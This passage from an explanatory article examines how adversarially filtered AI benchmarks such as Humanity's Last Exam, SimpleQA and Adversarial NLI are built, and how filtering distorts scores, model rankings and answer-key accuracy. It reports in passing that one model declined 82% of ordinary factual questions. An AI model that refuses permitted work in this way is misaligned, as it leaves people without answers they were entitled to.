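| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The random subset shows that less training data accounts for only about 4 points of the 30-point drop. The rest could mean RoBERTa had relied on shortcuts, or simply that AFLite removed easy items.

AFLite seems to remove both items that give away their answers and items that are genuinely easy. In a test on artificial data, Le Bras and colleagues gave 75% of the items a feature that revealed the answer, and AFLite removed most of those items. They also trained RoBERTa on one AFLite-filtered subset of SNLI and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts. On one of the three HANS categories, it scored 46.3%, compared with 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 19.6% after training on a random subset of the same size. Gains on several other tests were small or absent. People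 also did 10 points worse on filtered items, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove items that are genuinely easy.

Filtering also reversed the ranking of RoBERTa and people, with RoBERTa scoring 4.5 points higher than people on the whole dataset but 15.2 points lower on the filtered one. This reversal is weak evidence that people are better at the task, because AFLite removes items that are predictable for a model but has no step to remove items that people find hard.

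Le Bras and colleagues also applied AFLite to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and kept 40% of it. The best model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.5%. The remaining photographs included a butterfly's cocoon and chickadees in unusual poses, while the removed ones looked more alike. The filtered set tests unusual views well but under-represents the typical photographs that a model may mostly encounter in use.

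### Writing questions against a live model

A filter can only find hard questions that are already in the pool. Adversarial NLI (2020) instead had people write new questions for a live model to answer. The task was the same as in SNLI. A writer received a passage and a target answer, such as "contradicts", and wrote a sentence that fit that answer. The model responded immediately, and the writer could try again if it was right. If it was wrong, other people checked that the sentence did fit the target answer.

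The researchers did this in three rounds, each against a stronger model that had trained on the items from any earlier rounds. The questions were very hard for models of the time. When Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI and then on each round's own training items, it scored 58.5%, 48.3% and 50.1% on the three rounds. Dynabench, a web platform that Facebook's AI researchers helped create, extended the method to other tasks. Its designers wanted benchmark-building to be continuous, with new models replacing old ones as the target.

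People still build tests this way. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports on a three-week hackathon that began in November and offers $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that leading models still fail.

Coverage is harder to judge when people write questions against a model than when AFLite filters an existing pool. With AFLite, builders know how many items they removed and can inspect a sample. When people write the questions, there is no original pool to compare with, and unless the builders log abandoned attempts, nobody can tell how many ordinary questions the model would have answered correctly. Writers' habits also affect the mix, since someone who finds a kind of question the model gets wrong has good reason to write more like it.

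### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam tests submitted questions on models first and sends only the ones they get wrong to human reviewers. This saves a lot of expert time, and running a model on a question costs much less than having a specialist read it. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the exam as a harder successor to saturated tests such as MMLU.

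Nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the paper.

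Each question needed a short answer that graders could check and that a quick web search wouldn't reveal. The organisers ruled out proofs, explanations and questions about ethics. One question was how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

#### The models each question had to defeat

Contributors had to test each question before submitting it. They tested questions with an image on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions on those four models plus o1-mini and o1-preview. GPT-4o graded the answers.

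Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the paper gives two versions of the rule. According to its appendix, one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess. According to the main text, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing, which scores 20% when there are five options. One right answer from six models is about 17%, which satisfies both versions, but one right answer from four models is 25%, which satisfies only the appendix's version.

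The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts. The models got about 13,000 questions wrong, equal to 19% of the number of attempts, and the organisers sent these questions to human reviewers. The public exam has 2,500 questions, and the organisers kept a private set to check whether models had been trained on the public one.

Some of the attempts were revisions of earlier questions. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to revise the question, for example by changing the number of answer options. So these contributors, too, were partly writing questions to defeat live models.

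#### Human review and the subject mix

Each surviving question received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees, who scored it and suggested improvements. The organisers and a group of trained reviewers then chose the final set. Phan and colleagues wanted this review because models can fail a question that doesn't test advanced knowledge. For instance, reviewers were instructed to mark down questions that were hard only because they required a calculator or running code. But they could accept a question below graduate level if the models had failed it. Two rounds of audits before release led to corrections, and the final estimate was that experts disagreed with about 15% of the answers. More corrections followed after release.

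About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, and about 14% require an image. They cover over 100 subjects in eight broad groups, including classical ballet, marine biology and aerospace engineering, with a deliberate emphasis on mathematics. The share of mathematics questions can be roughly estimated from o3-mini's scores on the text-only questions, which were 18.6% in mathematics, an average of 8.8% across the other seven groups, and 13.4% overall. If those seven groups are about the same size, mathematics makes up a little under half of the text-only questions.

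The mix of questions depends on who contributed, what they chose to write about and which questions the models failed. It doesn't follow a curriculum or the work of any profession, so the overall score is hard to interpret as a measure of competence in a wider domain.

### Scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues report these first scores:

| Model | Score | Helped filter the questions? |
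|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | No |
| o1 | 8.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | 8.5% | No |
| o3-mini, high effort (text only) | 13.4% | No |

The last two models can't read images. On the text-only questions, o1 scored 7.8%.

#### Why the filtering models score above zero

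Four of these models were used to filter the questions but still got some right, mainly because a model can give different answers to the same question on different attempts.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions. A model never solves 600 of them, solves another 200 half the time and always solves the last 200, for an average score of 30%. If the builders run the model once on each question and keep the ones it fails, they keep all 600 that it never solves and about 100 that it solves half the time. On a second attempt, the model will solve about 50 of those 700, for a score of about 7%.

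The multiple-choice rule also admitted some questions that a model had answered correctly. If one of six filtering models had solved every multiple-choice question, the six would have averaged 4% on the whole exam from those questions alone.

Edits during review may also have helped models answer some questions. Reviewers had instructions to fix the formatting of formulas and turn images into text where possible, and according to the guidelines, models often got questions right after such changes. Phan and colleagues could have retested the questions and removed any that a filtering model now solved, but they decided to keep them. They warn that small differences between scores near zero aren't strong evidence of progress.

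#### Scores in late 2026

Phan and colleagues thought that models might pass 50% by the end of 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as a legacy test and uses HLE-Diamond instead. This is a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, from the organisations that built the original. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis reported these scores, from a single run without tools:

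| Model | HLE-Diamond score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 37% |

The top two models both scored 78% on the reasoning questions. On the knowledge questions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%, so the whole gap between their overall scores comes from knowledge. If reasoning questions made up 80% of the set, that gap would shrink from 4 points to less than 2.

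The set of questions has changed, so the rise from 8% to 68% isn't an exact measure of progress. The 68% may also be out of date. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model was released in November and ranks first on the company's overall index.

### The softer rule behind SimpleQA

SimpleQA tests whether models know short facts, such as who scored in a particular football match. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) explains that paid trainers wrote the questions, and that most of the questions had to be ones that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 answered incorrectly. A second trainer answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two trainers agreed. That left 4,326 questions, and OpenAI estimates that about 3% of them are faulty.

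This rule is much less strict than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. It exempted some questions, and for the rest it required an incorrect answer from only one of two models, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. A question that GPT-3.5 got wrong could therefore stay even if GPT-4o answered it correctly. GPT-4o scored just under 40% on the finished benchmark.

The questions were also repetitive. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report in *SimpleQA Verified* that 119 of them were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They think the trainers' incentives were probably to blame.

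Haas and colleagues removed such repetition, corrected the answer key and balanced the topics, leaving 1,000 questions. They tracked how each step changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines the share of all questions the model answers correctly with its accuracy on the questions it attempts.

| After this step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
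| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect websites' limits on AI use | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all leading models solve | 1,000 | 55.6 |

When Haas and colleagues had to choose between questions from the same source page, they picked at random from those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all failed. If there were none, they picked at random from all the page's questions. They also favoured hard questions when removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics. These newer models therefore influenced which questions were kept, but the final set could still include questions they answered correctly.

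Correcting the answers and the grading made the benchmark easier, so the last step removed 73 questions to make it harder again. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved all of them, removing them would have lowered its score from 58.4 to about 55.4, close to the reported 55.6. As with SMART filtering, the drop seems to come almost entirely from deleting questions that the model could already answer.

The changes that made the benchmark easier and those that made it harder roughly cancelled out, and the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested averaged almost the same score on both versions. GPT-4o, one of the filtering models, dropped by 3.5 points.

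### The choices that set the difficulty

#### Which models do the filtering

A stronger filtering model usually leaves harder questions. Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite on SNLI with features from three models of increasing strength. RoBERTa then scored 78.9% on the set filtered with the weakest model, 71.4% on the one filtered with BERT and 62.6% on the one filtered with RoBERTa itself. Even the weakest filter lowered RoBERTa's score by almost 14 points, so a builder with a limited budget can get much of the effect from a cheap model. The choice of filtering model can also skew comparisons, because filtering can lower the scores of the models used for it more than those of other models.

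#### Whether one model or all must fail

Suppose three models each solve 60% of a pool of questions, and their mistakes are independent. If all three have to fail a question, the builders keep 6.4% of the pool, and each model starts near zero. If one failure is enough, they keep 78.4%, and each model scores 49%. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so more of the pool would survive the first rule and less would survive the second, but the choice of rule can still move a model's first score from near zero to near 50%.

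These are the rules for some of the benchmarks above, along with a physics test called CritPt v2:

| Benchmark | When a question stays |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, exact answers | All four or six models fail |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | At most one model succeeds (the appendix's version) |
| SimpleQA, most questions | GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 gives a false answer |
| SimpleQA Verified, last step | At least one leading model fails |
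| CritPt v2, hard subset | At least one of seven models fails at least once in five attempts |

#### How many attempts each model gets

The effect of extra attempts depends on the rule for keeping questions. If a question is kept only when the model fails every attempt, extra attempts make the set harder. In the earlier pool of 1,000 questions, requiring five failures instead of one would leave about 606 questions, and the model would score about 0.5% on its next attempt at them instead of 7%.

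CritPt v2 drops a question only if all seven models solve it in all five attempts. A single mistake in 35 attempts therefore keeps a question in, and adding attempts makes a mistake more likely. According to Artificial Analysis, this rule removed 30 of the 70 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it also solved the 30 removed questions, its score on the full set would be 84%.

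Builders can use repeated attempts to measure reliability without selecting only questions that models get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts simple enough that a failure would be surprising. The best five models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires consistent success across repeated attempts and closely related prompts.

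#### Whether models can use tools

Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools get near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified, while the best model without them scores 55.6. The benchmark therefore measures how well models remember obscure facts, and a low score is a poor predictor of how well a model would do with web access.

Phan and colleagues instead used search to remove questions. If a model answered a question correctly only with search, they checked it by hand and removed it if the answer was easy to find online. This suits an exam meant to resist quick searches, but it also removes questions that take a minute to look up, which people often ask.

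#### What counts as getting a question wrong

A model can decline to answer instead of making a mistake. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction to give a best guess, and the average share of questions that models declined dropped from 15% to under 1%.

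If builders count refusals as failures when selecting questions, they will keep many that a cautious filtering model could have answered correctly. SimpleQA mostly avoids this problem because its rule required a false answer to keep a question.

### What a low first score shows

A low first score on an adversarial benchmark shows that people can still find many questions that have known answers but that the filtering models get wrong. It also shows that later models have room to improve. The score is more informative for a model that took no part in the filtering. Grok 2, which was not used to filter Humanity's Last Exam, scored only 3.0% on it, so it usually failed the same questions as the filtering models.

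But the score doesn't estimate how much of a subject a model can handle. Only about 13,000 questions got past the filtering models in over 70,000 attempts, even though contributors were trying to write questions the models would miss. So in most attempts, at least one model probably answered correctly. These numbers don't give any single model's success rate, because a correct answer from any one of six models was often enough to block a question. Still, the models could clearly do much more than scores of 3% to 8% suggest.

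Phan and colleagues interpret the low scores as showing a significant gap between models and human experts. The exam is evidence that specialists know things that the models of 2024 didn't. It's much weaker evidence about the size of the gap, because contributors chose questions that they could answer themselves, then discarded those that the models could answer. An expert on bird anatomy would presumably also fail most of the questions on mathematics or Biblical Hebrew.

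Filtering can also make early gains look larger than they are. In the pool of 1,000 questions, suppose a new version of the model always solves the 200 questions that the old one solved half the time, but still can't solve the 600 that the old one never solved. The score rises from 30% to 40% on the full pool, but doubles from 7% to 14% on the filtered set. Both gains come from greater reliability on questions the model could already sometimes solve.

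High scores by later models are easier to interpret. If the answer keys are mostly right and the questions haven't leaked into training data, a model that scores 68% can answer many questions that the leading models of 2024 got wrong. Phan and colleagues caution that even a high score would show expert-level performance only on questions with definite answers, and wouldn't by itself show that a model can do research independently.

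## How adversarial selection changes comparisons between models

Keeping only the questions that one model gets wrong lowers that model's score. It usually lowers other models' scores too, but by different amounts, because models don't all fail on the same questions. Two equally good models can therefore get very different scores.

### How the handicap arises

Suppose models A and B each solve about half of a pool of 1,000 items. A has a 90% chance of solving each of 500 items and a 10% chance of solving each of the other 500. B has the same two success rates, though its hard items may be different. The benchmark's builders run A once on every item and keep the ones it fails. That leaves about 450 of A's hard items and 50 of its easy ones, which A missed by bad luck.

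On a fresh attempt, A solves about 45 of the 450 hard items and 45 of the 50 easy ones, for a score of 90 out of 500, or 18%. B's score depends on how many of A's hard items are also hard for B:

| A's hard items that are also hard for B | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 18% |
| Three quarters | 18% | 34% |
| Half (no relation between the two) | 18% | 50% |
| None | 18% | 82% |

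If the two models' hard items are unrelated, B appears to lead by 32 points, although the models are equally good on the pool.

If the builders reported A's score from the filtering attempt, A would get 0%, and the rise to 18% on the next attempt would come entirely from chance.

The same calculation works for any pool. Let $p_i$ be A's chance of solving item $i$ and $q_i$ be B's, with averages $\bar p$ and $\bar q$. If the builders keep the items that A fails on one attempt, the expected scores in a large pool are

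$$\text{A's score} = \bar p - \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{1-\bar p} \qquad \text{B's score} = \bar q - \frac{\text{Cov}(p,q)}{1-\bar p}$$

The variance measures how much A's chance of answering correctly differs between items. The covariance measures how much A and B tend to do well on the same items. In the example, the variance is 0.4², or 0.16, and dividing it by 0.5 gives A's drop of 32 points. If B's hard items are unrelated to A's, the covariance is zero and B's score does not drop.

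Filtering can lower another model's score more than the filtering model's own. If B always solves A's 500 easy items and never solves the 500 hard ones, it still scores 50% on the pool but only 10% on the filtered set, where it solves just the 50 easy items. That is 8 points below A, because A sometimes gets a hard item right on a second try and B never does. So adding a fixed bonus to the filtering model's score cannot correct a ranking.

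### An experiment with 18 filtering models

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured these effects using AFLite, which removes items a simple classifier can predict. The study used 18 language models with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. These models are now very old, so the results are mainly useful for showing how filtering can distort a ranking.

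The study filtered four datasets. In SNLI and MNLI, a model judges whether one sentence implies another, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Each of the 18 models served separately as the filter, and all 18 were then tested on every filtered dataset. The copies used for testing were trained separately from those used for filtering. The results are averages over three training runs and three filtering runs.

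#### Lower scores and unstable rankings

Stronger filtering models generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. On the version filtered with a large version of DeBERTa, the strongest of the 18 models, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. Scores on the two common-sense tests fell less, and most models stayed well above chance.

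A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the filtering model got stronger. This fits the formula, because a weak model probably shares more of its failures with another weak model than with a strong one.

The models' ranking depended on the filter, even excluding cases where a model was tested on data it had filtered. On MNLI and SNLI, the strongest filters badly scrambled the ranking. On the common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied.

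Phang and colleagues point out that some of this instability is to be expected from a very hard test. With the strongest filters, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI, so a few answers could move a model several places in the ranking. A score near 40% is also noisier than one near 90%, and in most cases the first round of filtering removed more than half the items. Together, those two changes at least double the standard error.

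#### The penalty for the filtering model

Noise can't explain the other main result, because it always went in the same direction. When a model took a test filtered with its own base model, it typically fell several places compared with its rank on the full test. No model rose. (The lowest-ranked models had little or no room to fall.)

The penalty carried over even though the tested copies shared only their pretraining with the copies that did the filtering. A benchmark builder who leaves the filtering model out of the ranking but includes a close relative may therefore still be unfair to that relative.

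Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and stronger filters also left items on which the labellers agreed less. The items removed in the first round had consistently high agreement. Comparisons on the filtered tests therefore relied heavily on questions whose answers people disputed.

#### Questions that people wrote against a model

Phang and colleagues also ran smaller tests on two datasets that people had written to make a live model answer wrongly. In one of them, Adversarial NLI, the writers targeted BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. About half of the 18 models scored at chance on the first round. Most scored at chance on the later rounds, though the largest DeBERTa models did not.

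RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance on the two rounds written against it. The writers had collected sentences that led this particular model to a wrong answer, and a newly trained copy made many of the same mistakes. Difficulty alone can't explain the score, because random guessing gets about a third of the answers right.

AdversarialQA is a reading-comprehension test with separate sets of questions written against three models. Again, the sets written against stronger models were harder for all models, and there were signs of an extra drop in score for the targeted model. But only two of the targeted models across both datasets, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were among the 18, so this is much weaker evidence than the AFLite experiment.

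It is unclear how much of this applies to current models. The 18 models had trained on thousands of examples of each task, while a modern model usually answers without task-specific training. AFLite also works differently from most filters today, which remove the questions that the model itself answers correctly. The penalty could easily be larger or smaller, but any filter can create one if models fail on different questions.

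### Checks on newer benchmarks

Several benchmark builders have recently checked whether their choice of filtering model affected the results. Most report little distortion, but the checks vary a lot in what they could have detected.

#### Changing the filtering model

*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) generates questions that describe something, such as a mountain, without naming it and ask for a calculation based on its properties. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b writes the questions, then tries each one several times from memory and several times with tools. The builders discard the questions it solves too often.

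To test whether this choice mattered, Lee and colleagues filtered the same questions again using Llama 4 Maverick:

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Kept by the gpt-oss-120b filter | 113 |
| Kept by the Llama 4 Maverick filter | 193 |
| Kept by both | 89 |

The gpt-oss-120b filter kept 113 questions and the more lenient Llama filter kept 193, with 89 questions surviving both. This overlap is 78.8% of the gpt-oss-120b set but only 46% of the Llama set. The paper emphasizes the first figure, which depends on how lenient the Llama filter is, since a filter that kept every question would have scored 100%.

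In the same data, the choice of filter could reverse a ranking. Suppose a question counts as solved if a model did well enough on it for the builders to discard it. Across all the candidate questions, gpt-oss-120b solved 104 that Llama 4 Maverick didn't, and Llama solved 24 that gpt-oss-120b didn't, which put gpt-oss-120b ahead by 80. But on the 113 questions kept by the filter that used gpt-oss-120b, Llama solved 24 and gpt-oss-120b solved none. Fresh attempts would narrow Llama's lead on those questions, since some of gpt-oss-120b's failures were bad luck, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

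Lee and colleagues don't compare model rankings under the two filters. They left gpt-oss-120b out of their main ranking but included GPT-5.2, which is also from OpenAI. Judging by their breakdown of scores, GPT-5.2 got about 11% of the answers right and Llama 4 Maverick got about 18%, even though GPT-5.2 more often identified the thing described. This might be a family penalty like the one in the 2021 experiment, or GPT-5.2 might just have been worse at recalling exact figures. Only a ranking on the other filtered set, or on unfiltered questions, would help distinguish these explanations.

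#### Changing the cut-off

In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CAB to test whether models treat people differently because of their sex, race or religion. Software repeatedly rewrote each question to make a target model's answers more biased, and the researchers kept questions that scored above a threshold. They used five target models and ranked nine others.

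Moving the threshold from 1.25 to 3 left the order of the nine models almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on how strict the threshold is. We can learn little from this about whether the ranking depends on the choice of target models, because the same five produced the questions at every threshold.

In a more direct check, Staab and colleagues compared each ranked model's results on sets of questions developed against different target models. The results varied little, and models didn't give biased answers significantly more often to questions developed against their own family. The variance between sets averaged about 0.02, roughly what chance would produce with around 30 questions per set. That is too few questions to reveal a small family effect.

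The distortion may be low partly because CAB measures bias. If most models have picked up the same stereotypes, a question that brings out bias in one will often bring it out in others. That needn't be true of mathematics or coding, where models can have quite different weaknesses.

#### A filter that could help the filtering models

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese test of medical ethics, selected prompts in the opposite direction. To collect harmful requests that a model ought to refuse, it started with 3,350 candidate requests and kept the 1,935 that at least two of five filtering models refused. It then turned these into conversations that gradually lead up to the harmful request. Since the filter kept requests that the filtering models handled well, any bias should raise the scores of those models' families.

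Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five filtering families with three from other families. These are the average safety scores out of 10:

| Group | Models | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Families not used in filtering | 3 | 6.17 |

They argue that a general advantage would have lifted all five families above the comparison group, but two fell below it. A test across the models found no significant difference (p = 0.30). However, the 95% interval for the filtering families' advantage ran from 0.03 to 2.11 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no advantage to a very large one.

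These families also differ in how safe they are. Without the filter, Gemini might have scored even lower and Claude just as high. Adding more comparison models would narrow the interval but wouldn't separate the filter's effect from real differences in safety. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out a remaining effect and suggest having people or independent models validate the questions.

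The one clear difference was that Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by Claude than on those written by other models, after adjustments for each model's quality and each question's difficulty. Gemini and Qwen showed no significant difference.

#### Filtering against a developer's own models

OpenAI's science benchmark FrontierScience tests recent leading models. According to *FrontierScience* (2026), OpenAI discarded or changed preliminary questions that its internal models answered well. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) says the results are therefore probably somewhat biased against those internal models.

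GPT-5.2 still came first, scoring 77% on the 100 olympiad-style questions and 25% on the 60 research tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* gives 71% and 18% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 66% and 16% for Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the olympiad questions.

GPT-5.2 ranked first despite any handicap, and its real lead over Gemini 3 Pro may be larger than the one point measured. But one point is far too small to establish an order, since the interval around either score is about ±8 points. The size of any handicap also can't be measured without scores on the questions that OpenAI discarded, or on the original versions of those it changed.

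#### What a direct test would involve

GPT-4o's score dropped 3.5 points on SimpleQA Verified, which it had helped to filter. One would expect that filtering to lower its score, but the builders also corrected answers and rebalanced topics, so the filtering may not explain the whole drop.

Dubrovsky and Gureeva (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, searched for rewordings of MMLU questions that kept the meaning but lowered one recent model's score while barely affecting the others. They found some, and these changed the models' ranking. Because they were looking for such cases, their result shows that selective weaknesses exist, but not that ordinary filtering collects many of them.

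None of these checks repeats the 2021 design with current models, which would mean filtering one pool with each model in turn and ranking all the models on every filtered version. Anyone who has two recorded attempts per model on an unfiltered pool could do this without running the models again. They would filter with one model's first attempts, score every model on its second attempts, and repeat with each of the other models as the filter. Until someone does this on a range of subjects, it seems safest to assume that a model used for filtering, and models closely related to it, are at some disadvantage of unknown size.

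### Comparing scores from different years

Builders often filter again when models improve, and each new filter changes what a given score means. Take the pool of 1,000 items from before and add a stronger model, C. It has a 90% chance on 750 items and a 10% chance on the other 250, all of which are also hard for A. The builders make a first edition from the items that A fails and later a second edition from the items that C fails:

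| | Whole pool | First edition (filtered with A) | Second edition (filtered with C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 18% | 23% |
| Model C | 70% | 54% | 30% |

C's score falls from 54% on the first edition to 30% on the second, although C hasn't changed. Its lead over A is 20 points on the pool, 36 on the first edition and 7 on the second. Comparing A's published score on the first edition with C's on the second gives a 12-point gap, which doesn't match any of these leads.

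Builders can link the two editions by running a group of older models on the new edition or by including the same set of items in both. The shared items should come from the pool before filtering, because items that survived both filters put the models used in either filter at a disadvantage.

#### Linking many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index extends this idea to dozens of benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It uses the same curve as the two-parameter version of item response theory, but each data point is a model's score on a whole benchmark instead of its answer to one item:

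$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b))}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, the counterpart of an item's discrimination.

Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to put the benchmarks on a common scale. For example, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the older one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on the older benchmark, so its capability is 0. It scores 12% on the newer one, so that benchmark's difficulty is about 2. A new model then scores 73% on the newer benchmark, so its capability is about 3. The formula predicts that the new model would score about 95% on the older benchmark, though nobody has run it there.

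The real calculation fits all the values at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because such models provide few links between benchmarks. The fitted values predicted actual scores fairly well, explaining an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

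The data can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units, so someone has to choose them. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, itself an adversarially filtered test, to 0. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Epoch AI lists 41 benchmarks in the index and warns in its guide to the scores that a value means nothing in isolation, so only differences between models are meaningful.

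#### What linking can't correct

This kind of index can correct for a new edition that is harder for every model, because the added difficulty goes into $D_b$, but it can't properly represent a test that is harder for just one. If builders filter a benchmark using model A, A's extra failures appear partly as lower estimated capability and partly as a gap between its predicted and actual scores.

Those gaps between predicted and actual scores can still be informative. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. They take this as weak evidence that developers concentrate on different skills. If a model used to filter a benchmark scored below its prediction on that benchmark, the gap would look the same, and the index alone wouldn't show whether the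 filtering had handicapped the model or the model had a real weakness.

New adversarial benchmarks are also the hardest to place on the scale. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. When nearly all scores are close to zero, many values of $D_b$ fit about equally well. Adversarial selection produces such scores at first, so a benchmark's estimated difficulty may change a lot once models begin to solve it.

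The index depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. Adding each new edition of a filtered benchmark as a separate test could have a similar effect.

### Reducing the distortion

The simplest precaution is to score the models used for filtering on fresh attempts. This removes the artificial zero, but A still gets only 18% in the first example, so builders should treat fresh scoring as a minimum requirement.

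Leaving the filtering models out of the ranking avoids comparing A's 18% with B's 50%. CAB and SSP-Bench both do this. It works best when few people still need to compare the filtering models, as with older or smaller models. But weaker filters usually leave easier questions, and models related to the excluded ones can still be disadvantaged. Phang and colleagues similarly recommend not judging an adversarial dataset's difficulty by the score of the model used to create it.

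Builders can also filter with models from several families. If the items A finds hard are unrelated to those B finds hard, and the builders keep only items that both fail, about 250 of the 1,000 items remain. Each model scores 18% on a fresh attempt, so the comparison between them is fair again. A third model that is just as good, but whose hard items are unrelated to theirs, would still score 50%. Filtering this way therefore lowers scores equally for the families used in the filter but leaves models from other families with an advantage. Phang and colleagues note that filtering with several models also costs more and doesn't solve the problem of disputed answers.

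The most informative remedy is probably to also score every model on a random sample of the unfiltered pool. With 400 items, A and B would each score about 50%, give or take 5 points, which would show that the filter produced most of B's 32-point lead on the filtered set. The sample also shows how far each model's score drops after filtering, and a much larger drop for the filtering model's family would be direct evidence that the filter handicaps that family.

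Testing models on a sample of the unfiltered questions requires answer keys for questions that the builders planned to discard. It also requires a pool to sample from, or a log of every attempt if people wrote the questions against a live model. The sample is less useful when the pool is very easy. If the leading models all solve 99% of it, the sample can show that they are close on ordinary questions, but not which one is better on the hard ones that remain. For that comparison, builders can make several versions of the filtered set, each with a different filtering model, and trust only the differences between models that appear in all of them.

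## How adversarial selection collects wrong answer keys

A model fails a question whenever its answer doesn't match the answer key, even if the model is right and the key is wrong. Builders who keep only the questions that models fail therefore discard most of the sound questions and keep most of the wrongly keyed ones, so the share of wrong keys can be much higher in the benchmark than in the original pool.

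### How a small error rate grows

Suppose a pool of 10,000 questions has 200 wrong keys, or 2%. The filtering models fail 190 of those 200 questions and happen to match the wrong key on the other 10. The share of wrong keys among the survivors (the questions that the builders keep) then depends on how many of the 9,800 sound questions the models also fail:

| Sound questions that the models fail | Sound survivors | Wrongly keyed survivors | Wrong keys among survivors |
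|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 190 | 16% |
| 3% | 294 | 190 | 39% |

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, writes the relationship as

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here $\theta$ is the share of surviving questions with a wrong key, $\pi$ is the share of wrong keys in the whole pool, $c$ is the share of wrongly keyed questions that survive, and $f$ is the share of all questions that survive. In the second row of the table, 484 of the 10,000 questions survive, so $f$ = 0.0484 and $\theta$ = 0.02 × 0.95 / 0.0484, or 39%.

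Filtering the same pool with stronger models usually raises the error rate of the questions that remain. Stronger models solve more of the sound questions, which lowers $f$, but they are unlikely to match more of the wrong keys.

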